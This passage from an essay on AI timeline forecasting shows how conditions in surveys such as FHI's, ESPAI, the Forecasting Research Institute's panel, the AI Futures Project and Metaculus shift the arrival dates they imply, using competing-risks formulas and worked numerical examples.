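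For these surveys, the curve G is therefore still conditional on no catastrophe coming first, although it includes the chance that AI proves too hard to build. The "never" answers are subject to the same condition. Two of the 35 FHI responses implied that human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and three implied an eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The bracket method from the section on "never" answers gives a group average π between 81% and 93%, conditional on no catastrophe.

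The two clauses exclude slightly different things. Both exclude nuclear war. A treaty banning large AI training runs is not a global catastrophe, so FHI's respondents had to allow for it. It is unclear whether such a treaty counts as a "major negative disruption" to science, so two people with identical expectations could read that phrase differently and give different dates.

### Removing a no-disruption clause

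Statisticians call this a problem of competing risks. AI could arrive, or a disruption could end AI research for good, and whichever happens first prevents the other.

Suppose a respondent's answers, given on the assumption of no disruption, amount to a constant rate of arrival with a median wait of 20 years. The rate is a = ln 2 / 20, or about 0.0347 a year. Suppose also that a permanent disruption has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so its rate is c = 0.002. AI arrives around year u only if no disruption has happened by then, which has probability exp(−cu), and if AI then appears, which has density a × exp(−au). Multiplying the two and adding up over all years until t gives

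G(t) = [a / (a + c)] × [1 − exp(−(a + c)t)].

As t increases, the second bracket rises to 1, so the probability that AI ever arrives is

π = a / (a + c) = 0.0347 / 0.0367 ≈ 94.5%.

This respondent now has three median waits for AI: 20 years assuming no disruption, 20.5 years without either condition, and 18.9 years assuming AI does arrive. The last is the shortest because a longer wait gives a disruption more time to come first, so when AI does arrive, it tends to arrive early.

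The survey records only the 20-year figure. An analyst can't get the conditional curve F by dividing the survey's curve by π, because the survey's curve isn't G. Dividing it by 94.5% would give probabilities above 100% after about 84 years. The analyst has to remove the clause before applying the formula G = πF.

The yearly risk of 0.2% is only an illustration. The FHI questionnaire has no question about how likely a catastrophe is, so an analyst has to take a figure from elsewhere. The table gives the probability that AI ever arrives for other yearly risks and other waiting times.

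| Median wait without disruption | 0.1% yearly risk | 0.2% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 97% | 94.5% | 78% |
| 50 years | 93% | 87% | 58% |
| 100 years | 87% | 78% | 41% |

The clause hardly matters for someone who expects AI soon, but for someone who expects it in a century, it can matter more than any doubt about whether AI is possible.

The calculation assumes that AI would certainly arrive if nothing disrupted research. If the respondent gives that only a 90% chance, π is 90% of 94.5%, or 85%. The calculation also assumes constant rates, but only for convenience. For any other curve, the analyst multiplies the probability that AI would arrive in each period by the chance that no disruption has happened by then.

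The survey answers give useful bounds without a fitted curve. The imaginary respondent who gave all the FHI medians put a 40% chance on arrival between 2050 and 2150. With a 0.2% yearly risk of disruption from 2011, the chance of no disruption is 92% by 2050 and 76% by 2150, so that 40% shrinks to between 30% and 37%. Treating the earlier periods the same way turns her 50% chance of arrival by 2050 into 47% to 49%, and her 90% chance by 2150 into 77% to 86%. The estimates for late dates again change most.

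### Independence, and disruptions that only delay

A more doubtful assumption is that the two events are independent. An arms race might bring both AI and war closer. Or a stagnant, impoverished world might be slow to build AI and also more likely to collapse.

A respondent might think two futures equally likely, one with a median wait for AI of 10 years and the other with a median wait of 40. If the risk of disruption is 0.2% a year in both, the probability that AI eventually arrives is 93%. If the risk is 0.4% a year in the fast future and zero in the slow one, the probability is 97%, and if the risks are swapped, it is 91%. A survey that tells respondents to assume no disruption would produce the same curve in all three cases, so its answers can't show which case a respondent has in mind.

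Many disruptions would delay AI without preventing it. Suppose each one stops research for 20 years, after which work resumes at the old rate. AI then arrives eventually, so π returns to 1, but the median is still about 20.5 years, the same as with permanent disruptions. After 100 years, the chance that AI has arrived is 97% with no disruptions, 96% with 20-year pauses and 92% with permanent disruptions. An analyst who needs only the median therefore doesn't have to decide how many disruptions would be permanent, but anyone estimating π does.

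### Can the clause explain the late FAOL dates?

Grace and colleagues point out that ESPAI's FAOL question lacks a clause that its HLMI question includes. We can also use the competing-risks formula to test whether this difference explains why the FAOL dates are so much later than the HLMI dates.

The combined HLMI curve from 2023 reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A constant rate of arrival with a median wait of 24 years fits both points well, since it gives 11% after four years. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and the only difference was that FAOL respondents allowed for permanent disruptions, the risk of disruption would have to be about 2.9% a year to push the 50% date from 2047 to 2116. Respondents would then have to think it about as likely as not that research ends for good before machines can do everything.

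Even a risk this large would leave a 28% chance of arrival by 2037, while the FAOL curve gives only 10%. The missing clause might account for a year or two of the gap in dates, and the rest must come from other parts of the questions.

### When most panelists agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question is conditional on most of the institute's panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a median chance of 80%, and their median year if it happens was 2050. Combining these figures, as in the section on conversion, gives an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050. The superforecasters' figures give about 40% by 2047.

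A product of two group medians can be some way from the group's actual median. Suppose three experts give agreement before 2100 a chance of 50%, 80% and 100%, and their conditional chances for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, in some order. The medians are 80% and 50% whatever the order, and their product is 40%. But the median of the three outright chances depends on who gave which answer:

| Conditional chance from the 50%, 80% and 100% experts | Outright chances by 2050 | Median |
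|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 40%, 90% | 40% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 25%, 72%, 20% | 25% |
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 10%, 72%, 50% | 50% |

The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's two answers before taking the median.

The condition about agreement is harder to remove. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A system could meet this definition without convincing the panel, or convince the panel without meeting it. If x is the chance that such a system exists before 2100, then

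P(panel agrees) = x × P(agrees, if it exists) + (1 − x) × P(agrees, if it doesn't).

The same answer of 80% fits quite different beliefs about AGI itself:

| Chance that the panel agrees if AGI exists | Chance that it agrees if AGI doesn't exist | Implied chance of AGI before 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2% | 94% |
| 95% | 10% | 82% |
| 95% | 40% | 73% |

Panelists may also agree that AGI exists only some time after it arrives. If most of them agreed three years after the first AGI system went on sale, a median of 2050 for agreement would mean a median of about 2047 for AGI.

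The composition of the panel matters too. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post on the first three waves of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The computer scientists and industry experts together make up only 152 of the 339, so even if they all agreed that AGI existed, a majority would also need economists or policy specialists. According to a summary in the comments under the post, the monthly surveys are planned to end in 2028, so a forecaster thinking about 2050 has to imagine who would be on the panel by then.

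A vote gives the institute a definite result for scoring forecasts, even though people may argue for years over whether a particular system counts as AGI. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament instead asked when a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would affirm that AGI exists. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports median probabilities of 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100 for superforecasters, and 45.5% and 85% for experts.

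After the tournament, the institute also asked participants directly about AGI. The superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070 and the experts' was 25%. Both are well below the medians for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, even though that deadline is two decades earlier. This comparison can't show whether forecasters expect a judge to declare AGI too readily, because the questions differed in other ways. The direct question set a different standard, requiring cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Participants answered it without the tournament's incentives or group discussion, and the superforecasters' sample was larger, with 78 responding compared with about 30 for the Bostrom question.

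### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute's earlier report on the panel treated the answers to a similar question as probabilities, although the question hadn't asked for them directly. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported the answers as showing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

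A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote, for example, might be nearly certain to win, rather than 55% likely to. The reader also pointed out that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true in full. The institute accepted both points and changed its wording in the report and the post. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

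The correction was right, and the difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress really were rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. If she expects a vote share of 23% on average, her probability of rapid progress is

(0.23 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) ≈ 17%.

If she thinks 20% of the panel would choose it even without rapid progress, the same vote share implies a probability below 5%. Some respondents may also have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress. The average would then mix two quantities, which rewording the report cannot separate.

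The 2026 question about AGI does not have this fault. Either more than half of the panelists agree or they don't, so a probability is the right kind of answer. The panelists' agreement may still not match whether AGI has arrived.

### As fast as technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI milestones, has assumed in all its dates that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it admits that it had not been clear about whether its earlier dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed no such slowdowns.

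The condition suits the way the group forecasts. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the milestone at about May 2028. The inputs are all technical trends or thresholds, and none represents the chance of a law or a pause.

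A reader who wants to know when the milestone will actually happen has to put those chances back. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gives the Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, at full speed. Suppose the reader accepts these figures but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that regulation delays everything by five years. If the delay happens, the chance by January 2030 is zero, because it equals the full-speed chance by January 2025, and the milestone had not been reached by then. The overall chance is therefore two-thirds of 60%, or 40%. For January 2035, it is

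(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 60%) ≈ 73%.

The delay lowers the probability by 20 percentage points at the earlier date and by seven at the later one. A permanent disruption has a small effect at first and a larger one later, so anyone removing both conditions has to treat them separately.

The clarification also makes it harder to compare the group's forecasts over time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had not yet settled what those dates were conditional on, so a small difference between them and the August figures may not reflect a changed view of the technology.

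The condition makes the forecasts harder to check later. If 2030 passes without an Automated Coder, the forecasters can fairly reply that progress was not as fast as it could have been, and people may disagree about whether that was so. But including the chance of a slowdown in the date would combine a judgment about technology with a judgment about politics in one number. It is better to publish the full-speed curve alongside a separate probability of slowdown. The group's newer model can already estimate how policies that restrict computing power would affect progress, which is more useful to readers than an assumed five-year delay.

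### Dates beyond the end of the range

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. For a question about a date, a forecaster draws a probability curve over a finite range of years. Metaculus' *Question Writing* advises question writers to leave an end of the range open if there is even a small chance that the answer falls outside it.

If the upper end of the range is open, the curve can end below 100%. For example, if the range runs to 2100 and the curve reaches 80% there, the remaining 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. Within the range, the curve still follows G. If the upper end is closed, all the probability has to fall by 2100, so the curve shows G(t)/G(2100) instead. A forecaster who gives AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100 would then show 50% for 2050. The time limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's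 question sets the same condition, but the institute also reports the probability of arrival by the limit, which is 80% in this example.

An open-ended range doesn't help much if forecasters can't choose how much probability to put beyond its last date. Metaculus' *Numerical Question Updates*, an old announcement of changes to the site, describes a tool based on the logistic distribution. Users could not set the out-of-range percentage because the site calculated it from the rest of their curve. Suppose a forecaster wanted a 50% chance of AI arriving by 2045 and a 20% chance of it arriving after 2100 or never. On an ordinary time scale, the only logistic curve that fits also puts a quarter of its probability before about 2001. To express doubt about whether AI would ever arrive, she would have had to spread out her dates for the case in which it did. Metaculus expected a later update to allow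 curves with several peaks, which would give users almost full control.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts by taking their median, with more weight on recent ones. Because this is a median, a minority who think AI will never arrive may have little effect on the published out-of-range percentage.

### Putting the dates on the same footing

The table lists what each forecast supposes and what its dates therefore leave out.

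| Forecast | Supposition | Left out of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2011 | No global catastrophe halts progress | Catastrophes that end or delay research |
| Müller and Bostrom; ESPAI on HLMI | Science continues without major negative disruption | Catastrophes and perhaps severe restrictions on research |
| ESPAI on FAOL | None about disruption | No disruptions |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Agreement after 2100 or never, including AGI that the panel doesn't recognize |
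| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Progress is as fast as technically feasible | Government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns |
| Metaculus, open upper end | None | The timing of any arrival after the range ends |
| Metaculus, closed upper end | The event happens within the range | Later arrival and no arrival |

To compare two of these forecasts, one has to remove the assumptions they don't share. The section on conversion compared ESPAI's 2047 date for HLMI with an outright date of about 2057 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But ESPAI's date assumes that science continues undisrupted, and the institute's description of its question doesn't mention that assumption. Removing it, with a 0.2% yearly risk of permanent disruption, moves the HLMI date from 2047 to about 2048.

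The definitions make the remaining nine-year gap harder to interpret. HLMI includes physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers, while the institute's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost five times as much. Both differences imply that AGI should come first, yet its date is later. A delay before the panel agrees and the difference between the people surveyed could each explain some of this. The disruption clause explains almost none of it, because removing the clause moves the HLMI date by only about a year at any plausible yearly risk.
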